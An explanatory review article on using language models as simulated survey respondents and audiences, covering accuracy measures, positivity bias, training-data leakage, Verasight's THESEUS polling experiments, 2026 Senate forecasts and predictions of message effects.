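# Language models as simulated audiences and how well they predict human reactions

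## What a simulated audience is and how its accuracy is measured

A simulated audience is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that someone has prompted or trained to react as a particular person or group would. They then use the model's reactions instead of asking those people. The group might be voters hearing a slogan, shoppers looking at a new toothpaste, referees reading a paper or customers contacting a help line. Real people take weeks to recruit and expect payment, while a model returns answers in minutes at very little cost. How much to trust those answers depends on what the user wants to know.

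The idea is only a few years old. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the backgrounds of thousands of American survey respondents and compared its political answers, including vote choice, with theirs. They called the result a silicon sample, meaning a set of simulated respondents whose descriptions match a population. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) re-ran classic psychology experiments on simulated participants. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed that economists experiment on a simulated "Homo silicus" before paying for experiments on people.

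Companies now sell simulated audiences. Simile, a Palo Alto start-up, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's simulated consumers to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes vendors courting political campaigns with focus groups of artificial voters. Simile puts its accuracy at 85 to 99%, but that figure means little without knowing what the company compared.

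### From a persona to an answer

The model's input usually has three parts: a persona prompt, which describes the person the model is to answer as; a stimulus, such as an advertisement or a news story; and a question. Horton and colleagues borrowed a story from a 1986 study in which a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. They put a one-sentence persona before the story, ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and four answer options after it, from very unfair to completely fair. They ran GPT-4 a hundred times on each combination of six political views and four price increases. GPT-4 rated the increases as unfair when given left-wing personas and as less unfair when given right-wing ones, and it rated larger increases more harshly.

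Personas vary greatly in length. Aher and colleagues used little more than a title and a surname ("Ms. Olson"). Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories and let the model finish the last sentence. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used much longer personas for 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, each combining a demographic profile with the resident's own answers to 258 survey questions. A simulated respondent built from one real person's answers or interview is called a digital twin, though some pollsters use the term more loosely.

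The model's reply can take several forms. In the simplest, the model picks one option per call, and the researcher repeats the call with many personas and counts the answers. Some models also expose the probability they assign to each option before choosing, which the researcher can use directly. The researcher can also ask the model what percentage of a group would pick each answer. Finally, the model can write free text, which the researcher then has to convert into a number. One technique compares the text with reference statements for each point on the scale and assigns the rating whose statement it most resembles.

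These routes can give quite different results from the same model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked the same persona the same question 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the persona-question pairs, when its answers should have varied. They also compared the simulated answers to 100 opinion questions with real survey results, using total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. The distance was 0.46 when they counted one choice per persona and 0.22 when they asked the model once, without personas, to write down the whole distribution.

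More personas do not cure this sort of error. The simulated share for an answer $y$ is just an average over the $N$ personas $x_i$, for a stimulus and question $s$:

$$\hat{P}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y \mid s, x_i)$$

Averaging removes noise, but it doesn't correct an error that the model makes in the same direction for most personas. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found that the match to the real population levelled off at around 50 to 100 simulated individuals. On that evidence, a sample of 400,000 adds little accuracy unless the client wants to look at very small subgroups. Other choices may matter more than sample size. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how much demographic detail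 to supply, and how to present the scales.

### Four things one might want to know

Suppose a company will launch any product pitch that averages at least 3.5 on a five-point scale. A simulated audience gives pitch A 4.2 and pitch B 4.4, while real people give A 3.3 and B 3.7. The simulation correctly predicts which pitch people prefer, but it scores both too high, so the company would launch A even though real people rate it below 3.5. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is a common worry.

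For the launch decision, no. That decision turns on the level of the reaction, and the simulation is 0.9 too high on A and 0.7 too high on B. The company would launch both pitches, when people pass only B. The standard measure of level is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between simulated and human figures, ignoring direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} |s_j - h_j|$$

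Here $s_j$ and $h_j$ are the simulated and human averages for item $j$, and $J$ is the number of items. In the example, the error is 0.8, a fifth of the scale. The typical error can be small even when some items are far off. Bafna and colleagues had a median error of only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an error within 0.10 on 14 of their 22 questions. But their simulated residents walked a few times a week, while the real ones reported walking a few times a month.

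If the company could fund only one launch, the same simulation would have led it to the right pitch, because it ranks B above A, as people do. Two pitches are too few to learn much from, though, since a coin toss would order them correctly half the time. Rankings are best compared with a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which replaces each average with its place in the order and then correlates the two lists of places. It is 1 when the orders agree, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. An error that raises every average by the same amount doesn't affect it. Bafna and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.71 across their 22 questions.

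Now suppose B is a rewrite of A and the company wants to know how much the rewrite helped. This is a treatment effect, the difference in outcome between a group that received an intervention and one that did not. If the effect is 0.2 in the simulation and 0.4 among people, the simulated effect has the right direction but half the right size. Across many experiments, researchers correlate the simulated effects with the human ones. Miller (2025) reports in *Social Science Moves In Silico* that GPT-4's predictions for 476 treatments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects.

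That is a strong result, but correlation doesn't measure whether simulated effects are the right size. A simulation that doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation of 1. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the large comparisons and notes that simulated effects were on average larger than human ones. Some researchers instead count how often a simulation reproduces a statistically significant effect, but a model can score well on this measure by producing significant effects everywhere. In one set of 156 studies discussed in the paper, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

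Differences have one advantage over levels because subtraction cancels an error, though only if the error is the same on both sides. Hullman and colleagues give the example of comparing donations by political affiliation. If the model estimates slightly too high for one party and slightly too low for the other, the overall average can be exactly right while the difference between the parties is wrong.

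The averages for A and B don't show whether the simulation correctly predicted which customers liked which pitch. To test predictions about individuals, researchers correlate the simulated and real answers across people for each question separately, then average the correlations over questions. If they pooled all the questions instead, a model could score well by predicting that nearly everyone likes ice cream and dislikes parking fines, without distinguishing between any two people.

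Wang and colleagues found that predictions of individuals can become more accurate while the picture of the population becomes less accurate. Suppose 60% of people favour a policy and the persona gives no clue as to which ones. Predicting "favour" for everybody is right 60% of the time but portrays a unanimous public. Assigning "favour" and "oppose" at random in a 60:40 ratio matches the public's split but gets only 52% of individuals right (0.6² + 0.4²). Argyle and colleagues claimed to match the answers of groups, not to simulate a specific person.

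### Spread, and how well people predict themselves

A simulation can get every average right and still misrepresent how much people disagree. Comparing the variance of the answers, or their full distributions, checks this directly. In the Baltimore study, the simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, against 0.10 for the real ones. Overall variance can also mislead, because simulated groups tend to differ too much from each other while their members differ too little, and the two errors partly offset each other. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human one, with too little variation inside each party. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports the same combination in the Pew Research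 Center's tests, where the simulated answers exaggerated differences between demographic groups and some answers were nearly universal.

People do not always give the same answers when asked the same questions twice, so no simulation should be expected to match them perfectly. Test-retest reliability measures how consistent people's answers are, and it serves as the upper limit for a simulation's accuracy. If people repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later and a digital twin matches 68% of the originals, the twin's normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. A vendor might quote either the 68% or the 85%, so it is worth checking which. Rankings can be scored the same way. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a method that ranked personal-care products at about 90% of human test-retest reliability.

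Researchers can estimate a ceiling on accuracy for a population by splitting the human sample at random and measuring how well one half predicts the other. Bafna and colleagues did this a thousand times. The two halves ranked the average answers almost identically (0.98), so the model's 0.71 reflects real error. The halves agreed at only 0.35 on which questions divide conservatives from liberals. The model's 0.08 there is poor, but no model could have scored very high, since the two camps hardly differed on local matters like open windows and neighborhood shops. Composite scores need a ceiling just as much. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scores simulated respondents on six statistics at once, and held-out answers from real people reached only about 0.83.

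Simulated people should also be about as consistent as real ones. Bang and colleagues tested common ways of adding variety, such as more randomness or a richer backstory, on one open model. The spread of answers looked better because each simulated respondent became more erratic. Their consistency over repeated questioning fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level over ten days, and a pollster tracking them would have seen about twice the real amount of opinion change.

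### Positivity bias

Both simulated scores in the pitch example are too high. Positivity bias is a systematic tendency of simulated people to rate higher, agree more or resist less than real people do. The mean absolute error can't reveal this bias because it ignores whether each error is positive or negative. The average of the signed errors can, and here it is +0.8. Subtracting 0.8 from both simulated scores gives 3.4 and 3.6, so the company correctly launches only B. But finding this correction required ratings from real people, and the next pair of pitches may need a different one.

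The bias takes different forms, with different effects. The pitches get scores, grades or purchase intentions that are too high. This lenience makes any decision that depends on a threshold unreliable. It can also make rankings less accurate, because scores crowded near the top of a scale leave little room between a good option and a very good one.

Simulated people can be too cooperative in conversation, which may not involve any rating. A simulated customer might volunteer the order number, accept the first explanation and never lose patience, making a support bot look more capable than it is. A simulated opponent in a negotiation might concede after one decent argument, leaving a trainee overconfident.

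Socially desirable self-reports are flattering claims that simulated people make about themselves, such as that they exercise, save, recycle or hold no prejudices. Human respondents also tend to give the answer that looks good instead of the true one, which is called social desirability bias. If real people overstate their virtue in a survey, a simulation that matched their actual behavior would be counted as wrong. Simulated answers to such questions therefore show positivity bias only to the extent that they are rosier than what people report. *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of the evidence, describes a 2024 experiment in which a model fell back on "harmless" answers about race, gender, religion and sexuality whatever persona it had. The simulated Baltimore residents' eagerness to walk might be another case, or the model might have misjudged how people in Baltimore get around.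 The same simulated residents erred toward pessimism about housing, expecting more trouble finding an equivalent home than real residents did.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to, overlaps with all this but is not the same. A prompt that reveals which product the researcher hopes to sell may well lead the model to flatter the researcher, but a simulated customer can be too patient with a support bot without flattering anyone.

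### When the model may have read the answers

Every measure so far assumes that the model is predicting human responses rather than recalling them. Language models learn from text that includes published polls, famous experiments and the papers about them. If the human results were in that text, the model may be recalling them, and a close match is then little evidence that it can predict answers to questions it hasn't seen. Simulations are usually needed for questions that have no published answer, such as how people will react to a company's unreleased pitch.

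Hullman and colleagues formally state that a model's performance on the tested scenarios is a fair guide to its performance on others only if it was not trained on any of the tested scenarios. They call this requirement "No Training Leakage." Most developers of leading models publish a cutoff date but not the training data, so outsiders can rarely check whether the requirement is met. Hullman and colleagues also cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared a model's predictions with human ones on scenarios that were new to the model.

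Changing the material partly guards against a model repeating results it has memorized. Aher and colleagues invented variations on classic experiments, including a new obedience scenario to replace the one with electric shocks. Horton and colleagues translated the snow-shovel story into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten variants, such as one about a bakery that raises its prices before a holiday, and ten more meant to provoke different answers. These changes guard against word-for-word recall, but a model may still have learned from its training data that people resent price gouging and apply that to the bakery. Horton and colleagues regard such absorbed social science as part of what makes the models useful. For prediction they seem right, because general knowledge, unlike a memorized percentage, carries over to new cases.

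Testing a model on studies published after its cutoff date is stricter. Miller reports that GPT-4 did as well on such studies as on older ones, which is evidence against memorization as the explanation for its result of 0.85. Newer models are harder to check this way because their training data are more recent and many can search the web during a test.

The cleanest design makes the predictions before any human answers exist. On July 8, 2026, before the Baltimore survey went out, Bafna and colleagues registered GPT-4.1's predictions for its 22 new questions, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Its predictions achieved a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two simple statistical forecasts based on the previous year's answers. Because there were so few questions, the 95% interval around the 0.71 is wide, from 0.34 to 0.90.

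## Opinion polls answered by simulated voters

Silicon samples became well known through studies of American elections. Argyle and colleagues based their personas on people who had answered the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, around the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. *AI-generated survey data* reports that GPT-3's simulated votes correlated with the respondents' own at 0.90 to 0.94 across those years. The links between answers also looked similar to those in the human data. Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two categorical answers are associated on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human value by only 0.026 on average.

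Sun and colleagues got a similar result in 2024 with less information. They drew each persona's traits at random from the known make-up of a group, so they didn't need records of individual people. For the 2020 presidential vote, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the simulated and real splits was 0.0004, according to the same review. In an even two-way race, that is an error of little more than a percentage point. About 200 personas were enough for a stable estimate.

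Presidential votes are unusually easy to predict, though, because most Americans vote with their party. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) set a harder task in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to adopt personas based on ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 and rate various political and social groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied far less from person to person.

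Bisbee and colleagues also used the simulated answers as a political scientist would, to estimate how traits relate to attitudes, such as whether older people feel warmer toward a group after accounting for party and education. According to Porter's summary in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), 48% of the relationships differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of those (roughly 15% of all the relationships) pointed in the opposite direction. This doesn't necessarily contradict the tiny average difference in Argyle and colleagues' study, because an average over many pairs of answers can be close to zero even when particular pairs differ substantially in both directions. Vote choice is also more predictable than warmth toward a group.

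The same prompt also gave different results over three months, during which the underlying model had changed. This is a serious problem for tracking opinion, because a model update looks just like a change in public opinion. A pollster can avoid it by downloading an open model and never updating it. Sensitivity to the prompt is harder to avoid. Even reordering the same facts about a respondent can move a national estimate by ten points or more.

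### Pollsters try it themselves

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization in Washington, published its own experiment with simulated respondents, which it calls digital twins. Each twin answered from a profile. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Shortly before the November midterms, Michael Dimock, Pew's president, wrote in *The Hill* that synthetic surveys are not a reliable substitute for public opinion.

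Stereotyping is a more plausible explanation for both errors than a general lean to the left or right, because Republicans and Black adults mostly vote for different parties. In May 2026 Pew Research Center had already warned that AI estimates can stereotype demographic groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. A model that has learned that Black Americans lean Democratic may well portray them as more uniformly Democratic than they are. It would then be least accurate for people who don't fit the pattern, and accuracy does drop sharply for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans.

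The most detailed figures on errors like these come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of its own human panel. It has a commercial interest in simulated respondents failing, but it publishes its prompts and question wordings and reports the cases where the simulation did well.

Verasight first polled 1,500 American adults in June 2025, then wrote a persona for each respondent from their demographics and party and had several models predict the answers. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main results. The models were off by 4 to 23 points on approval of President Trump and on the generic ballot (which party's candidate for Congress people would vote for). Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points. For Black respondents, the error reached 15 points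 on disapproval of Trump, and Futurism notes that the model exaggerated their disapproval, which fits the stereotyping explanation.

The simulated respondents also almost never answered "don't know," while about 3% of the real ones did. That three-point gap matters little for Trump approval, but many people have no view on less familiar subjects, and a simulation that gives them one reports opinions they don't hold. Verasight asked about one such subject, whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) recall in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that GPT-4o-mini put the wrong side in the lead, exaggerated support for both sides and produced essentially no "don't know" answers. It also recorded about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him.

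Verasight tried to improve its predictions by using a better model, GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning, and by adding each respondent's real turnout history and view of Trump's tariffs to the personas. Predictions for the generic ballot improved, but those for Trump approval got worse, and Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gives an error of 11.3 points on immigration attitudes. With an ordinary statistical model, the analyst estimates from data how much each extra fact should count, but here the language model determines how much a tariff opinion counts, and nothing in the procedure ensures that this weight is correct.

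Simulations were more accurate on politics than on other subjects. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, January 2026), Verasight asked 2,000 adults questions from other pollsters and market researchers, then simulated the same people with GPT-5.2. Over 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other subjects, the mean absolute error was 14.5 points per answer option. Verasight excluded questions that allowed several answers from this analysis because the simulation did so badly on them. It found that the model failed to select options that real people chose.

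### THESEUS, built to give the method its best chance

After those results, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest simulated poll they could, which they named THESEUS. It starts with 1,000 adult citizens sampled from the 2023 American Community Survey, a very large survey by the US Census Bureau. Each simulated voter, or "agent," is given one real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location, along with facts about the local area such as its median income and 2020 presidential vote.

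The Census Bureau doesn't ask about politics, so Verasight filled in the missing answers with statistical guesses. It pooled about 15,000 interviews from ten of its own surveys and trained separate models to predict party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits from demographics and geography. It then used the models to assign those traits to each agent.

GPT-5.4 received each agent's profile as an interview record. It was prompted to reason step by step about how the person's party, past vote, background and news habits would shape their views, and then to give a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions. It might rate an agent 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely to answer "don't know". Verasight then weighted the agents as pollsters weight real respondents, so that the sample matched the census on demographics and Verasight's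 own surveys on political attitudes.

One variant added a correction from above. The researchers asked a model to estimate directly what share of the country would give each answer, and moved the agents' probabilities until the national figure lay halfway between the two estimates. If $p_i$ is agent $i$'s original probability of giving an answer, the new probability $p_i'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'} = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} + \delta$$

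with the same $\delta$ for everyone. This moves undecided agents more than committed ones. With $\delta = 0.4$, an agent at 50% goes to 60%, while an agent at 95% only goes to 97%. The correction helped, particularly on recent events, but the result is then partly a forecast by a model that has skipped the personas altogether.

THESEUS missed the real figures by 6.6 points on average. The errors varied greatly by question, as these ten of the 16 show:

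| Question | Average error per answer option (points) |
|---|---|
| Generic ballot for Congress | 1.8 |
| Trump approval | 2.1 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 4.1 |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack | 5.4 |
| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 |
| Considering a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| Tax cuts against social spending | 11.0 |
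| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The errors in the last row are averages per answer option, so they understate the total mismatch. The Venezuela question had five options, and an average miss of 12.8 points on each means that 32% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers for the results to match the real public's. For the generic ballot, the equivalent figure is under 3%.

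No real poll would reproduce the benchmark exactly either, so Verasight worked out how much error to expect from sampling alone. It drew 100 random samples of 1,000 people from its own interviews and measured how far, on average, each sample's figures fell from the full data. Verasight calls this the sampling floor. Theory gives nearly the same thing. For an answer that a share $p$ of the public gives, a random sample of $n$ people will miss by about

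$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on average. With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is 1.3 points. THESEUS was therefore close to the floor on Trump approval and the generic ballot, and several times above it on most of the other questions. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

The floor covers only random sampling error. Real polls also have errors because some kinds of people don't answer them, and a comparison with Verasight's own panel can't detect those errors. The comparison also somewhat favors THESEUS, because the same interviews supplied its agents' attitudes, its weights and the benchmark.

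### Why some questions went so badly

Morris and colleagues argue that THESEUS works when stable political identity largely determines the answer. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and the generic ballot. They are much weaker predictors of how closely someone has followed the news from Venezuela, which broke after the model's training data ended.

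This explanation seems partly right, but it doesn't fit the whole table. Mass deportation and DC statehood are party-line issues too, and THESEUS missed them by about 9 points. Pollsters ask about Trump approval and the generic ballot far more often, so the model's training data contain thousands of published results on them. With only 16 questions, it's hard to say how much of the success comes from party and how much from the model having seen earlier results.

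The prompt may also have caused some of the errors. Earlier simulations had produced almost no "don't know" answers, so Verasight's instructions specified expected rates of 2 to 5% for familiar questions and 18 to 35% for obscure ones. They also named DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation policy as topics on which many people would have no opinion. Questions on those four topics produced four of the five largest errors. These questions may just be hard, but the instruction may also have created too many undecided agents. Either way, THESEUS's designers largely assumed its rate of "don't know" answers, so that rate can't count as a prediction by the simulation.

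Step-by-step reasoning helped most, cutting the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude barely changed the overall error, and a smaller version of GPT-5.4 did about as well as the full one. Adding current news to the prompt increased the error on most questions, because the agents all converged on the national picture in the news summary.

Verasight attributes 3.6 of the 6.6 points to the imputed attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. The split is rough, because the 3.6 is the average error in the agents' traits, such as the share who are Democrats, and an error in a trait needn't produce an equal error in the answers. But the split means a better language model alone might not bring the error close to the floor.

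### Fourteen Senate races

All of these tests compared simulated answers with existing surveys. The November 2026 midterms allowed a cleaner test. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns froze their forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before election day. They drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed model of the electorate, adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 party identification figures. GPT-6-sol, a much newer OpenAI model, estimated each persona's probability of voting for each candidate.

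| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean toward Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error across races, which gives large misses more weight. The margin is the gap between the two main parties, and the results were preliminary returns.

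The polls clearly did better on the margin, though one extra winner out of 14 means very little. Much of the difference comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. The squared root-mean-square error is the square of the average lean plus the variance of the errors around it, so one can take the lean out:

$$\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2} \approx 6.0 \qquad \sqrt{6.4^2 - 3.8^2} \approx 5.1$$

Removing the shared lean shrinks the gap between the simulation and the polls from 1.9 points to 0.9. The simulation was nearly as good as the polls at predicting which states were better or worse for each party, but considerably worse at predicting the overall level. With 14 races, the remaining 0.9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

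Human polls had a milder version of the same Republican lean. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that they generally got the direction of the election right but understated the Democrats' advantage. Verasight had also fitted the simulated electorate to the 2024 election, which Trump won, so the forecasts would come out too Republican if the model was slow to move those personas toward the Democrats. The errors by group are consistent with this explanation. Compared with a large survey of actual voters, the simulation did worst on young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, whose choices are the hardest to predict from a past vote.

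Fitting the electorate to 2024 also means that not all of the accuracy is due to GPT-6-sol. A forecaster with no language model could have started from the same state results and added a guess about the national swing. That forecast would be the right baseline for judging how much the simulated voters contributed.

### Too far apart or too close together?

Some of the answers in Pew's tests were nearly universal, and both Pew and Bang and colleagues found simulated groups too far apart, as described earlier. THESEUS instead pulled each party toward an even split, so its Republicans leaned too little to the right and its Democrats too little to the left. This led to errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. In the Senate test, simulated differences between groups were also too small, though they mostly ran in the right direction (their correlation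 with the real differences was 0.79).

One possible explanation is the form of the answer, because the same mistaken estimate can exaggerate a partisan divide or understate it, depending on whether the model picks one answer or gives probabilities. Suppose 85% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats approve of a president, and a model given only each persona's party estimates the chances of approval at 75% and 25%. If the model has to pick one answer per persona, it may pick the more likely one every time. All the simulated Republicans then approve and all the simulated Democrats disapprove, so the gap between them is 100 points when it should be 70. If the researcher averages the probabilities instead, the gap is 50 points.

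The evidence mostly fits this. Jang and colleagues showed that GPT-4o often repeats a single answer when its answers should vary. When Verasight had GPT-4o-mini predict an answer for each persona in 2025, the model exaggerated Black disapproval of Trump. THESEUS and the Senate forecasts used probabilities, and both compressed differences. Pew's nearly universal answers would also fit if each of its twins picked one option. But Verasight also changed the model and the personas between 2025 and 2026, so its results can't isolate the effect of the answer format.

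The format also can't explain why THESEUS understated how heavily the parties lean to one side, but didn't do the same for Black voters, young people or college graduates, who also lean heavily to one side. Averaging probabilities should have understated the lean of those groups as well.

The imputed attitudes probably explain the difference. THESEUS took race, age and education from real census records, but it guessed party, ideology and past vote with separate models, each based on demographics and geography. If those guesses are independent of each other, they will produce combinations that are rare in reality. For example, people of a certain demographic type might be equally likely to be Democrats or Republicans, and equally likely to have voted for either candidate. Nearly all the Democrats among them actually voted for the Democrat, but independent guesses would give half of them a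 Republican vote, and a language model given such a mixed profile will predict answers somewhere in the middle. The national total stays about right because just as many Republicans are mismatched, but the estimates for both parties move toward 50/50. This would explain how a simulation could miss Trump approval by 2 points overall but by more than 10 within party groups.

The Senate forecasts are harder to explain this way. They also compressed demographic divides, which suggests that the answer format, or a tendency of the model to avoid extreme probabilities, plays a part too. A direct test would take little effort. It would give one model the personas of real respondents whose party is known, and ask once for a single choice and once for probabilities. Until someone does that, the best guess is that asking for a single choice exaggerates differences between groups, asking for probabilities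 flattens them, and imputed party labels made the flattening in THESEUS worse.

Anyone who needs only the national figure may do better to ask the model for it directly than to simulate individuals with personas. The survey platform Prolific, which sells access to human respondents, polled 996 Americans on politics and consumer questions and then tried to reproduce the results. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating individuals from demographic personas tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model for the overall figures. Jang and colleagues' comparison also favored asking directly. But direct questions produce no simulated individuals to analyze, and customers are often paying for those.

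### Beliefs that fit together too well

Pollsters can use simulated individuals to study combinations of opinions, such as how many people want both lower taxes and tougher gun laws. Campaigns care about these voters because they might be open to persuasion. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested whether simulated people combine opinions as real people do. They gave 28 language models personas based on demographic traits and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a major academic survey of Americans.

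Political scientists call the tendency of one opinion to predict another "constraint." Barrie and Cerina measure it partly by the share of variation in answers that a single underlying dimension, such as left against right, can explain. If every pair among the 52 opinions had a correlation of 0.2, that share would be 22%. With correlations of 0.5 it would be 51%, and you could infer a great deal about someone's other opinions from just a few of them.

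Simulated voters' views on different issues were more strongly correlated than real people's. Many real people hold a conservative view on crime, a liberal one on health care and no consistent view on trade. A simulation can match the national figure on each question and still contain too few such people. A campaign that used it to look for persuadable voters would probably underestimate how many there are, and conclude that messages on different issues would appeal to the same people. The reversed relationships that Bisbee and colleagues found are also a reason for caution about this kind of analysis. Comparing national figures can't reveal either problem, because both concern how answers relate to each other.

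### What defenders can fairly claim

Few of the researchers here reject the method outright. Prolific's researchers support it for exploratory work where a rough direction is enough, and Verasight has recommended treating simulated answers as exploratory signals. Porter mentions a 2025 study of Chilean public opinion that found excellent results on some questions about trust, but accuracy varied a lot by question and demographic group.

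Pretesting questions is probably the best use of simulated respondents in polling. Before paying for interviews, a pollster wants to know whether a question is confusing, whether its answer options cover what people might say, and whether nearly everyone will choose the same one. Mistakes in the simulation do little harm at this stage because real people still answer the final survey. Bafna and colleagues' preregistered test suggests that a model can give a useful idea of which questions will score high or low. Simulated respondents are less suited to finding questions that people can't answer, because they rarely say "don't know" without instructions.

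The case for using simulations on party-line questions is weaker than their accuracy suggests. THESEUS came within about 2 points on Trump approval, but anyone can look up that figure. Simulations would be more valuable where there are few polls, such as in a state legislative district. The Senate races are the closest test of this, and the simulations had errors of 8.3 points there, even in states where the model could draw on plenty of political coverage.

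Defenders can reply that real polls have problems too. Morris and colleagues estimate that only 0.5 to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, and the Senate polling averages were off by 6.4 points. A simulation that costs almost nothing and has an error within two points of that might be good enough for some purposes. But the simulations that did best relied heavily on human polling. The interviews behind THESEUS would cost $65,000 to $70,000 to collect, and the Senate forecasts needed Pew's figures on party identification. If simulations replaced those surveys, later simulations would have to use increasingly old data.

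None of this supports publishing simulated answers as public opinion, but some organizations already do so. *AI polls are fake polls* describes a March 2026 Axios story reporting that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. The story didn't mention that these "people" were language models run by Aaru, a start-up valued at $1 billion. Around the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a poll of 373 real people. Even a co-founder of Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences, found this addition hard to defend. If a pollster counted those agents as ordinary respondents, the poll's margin of error would appear to fall from 5.1 points to 4.4, even though no more people had been interviewed.

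## Predicting which messages change minds

Campaigns, charities and health agencies often want to know how far a message would change what people think. Simulated audiences have done considerably better at predicting this than at estimating what people think now, as a poll does. The best evidence comes from a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar and Luke Hewitt, which *Nature* published in July 2026. It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70 experiments, committing to their plans before they saw any data, so the human results are less likely to be flukes than those of a typical published experiment.

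In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same question. Ashokkumar and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4. In each condition, they gave the model that condition's text and the survey question, and had it answer as a representative range of Americans. The simulated effect of message $m$ is then the average simulated answer with the message minus the average in the comparison condition:

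$$\hat{\tau}_m = \bar{s}_m - \bar{s}_0$$

This gave them a simulated effect to compare with each of the 469 real ones, and the simulated and real effects correlated strongly. The correlation of 0.85 mentioned earlier comes from a 2024 preprint from the same project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. The preprint also covered 70 experiments, but it counted 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

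Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have memorized. The difference between this and 0.85 probably means little, because these were different experiments and a correlation depends on how much the real effects vary. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies not published or posted before the model's cutoff date. Prominent open models did well too.

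### Compared with human forecasters

Ashokkumar and colleagues also compared GPT-4's predictions with people's predictions of the same effects. The preprint described the model as equaling or surpassing human forecasters, while the *Nature* version says only that its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts. This is still a demanding comparison, because pooling averages many people's guesses, which cancels much of their individual error and usually makes the result more accurate than one researcher's guess.

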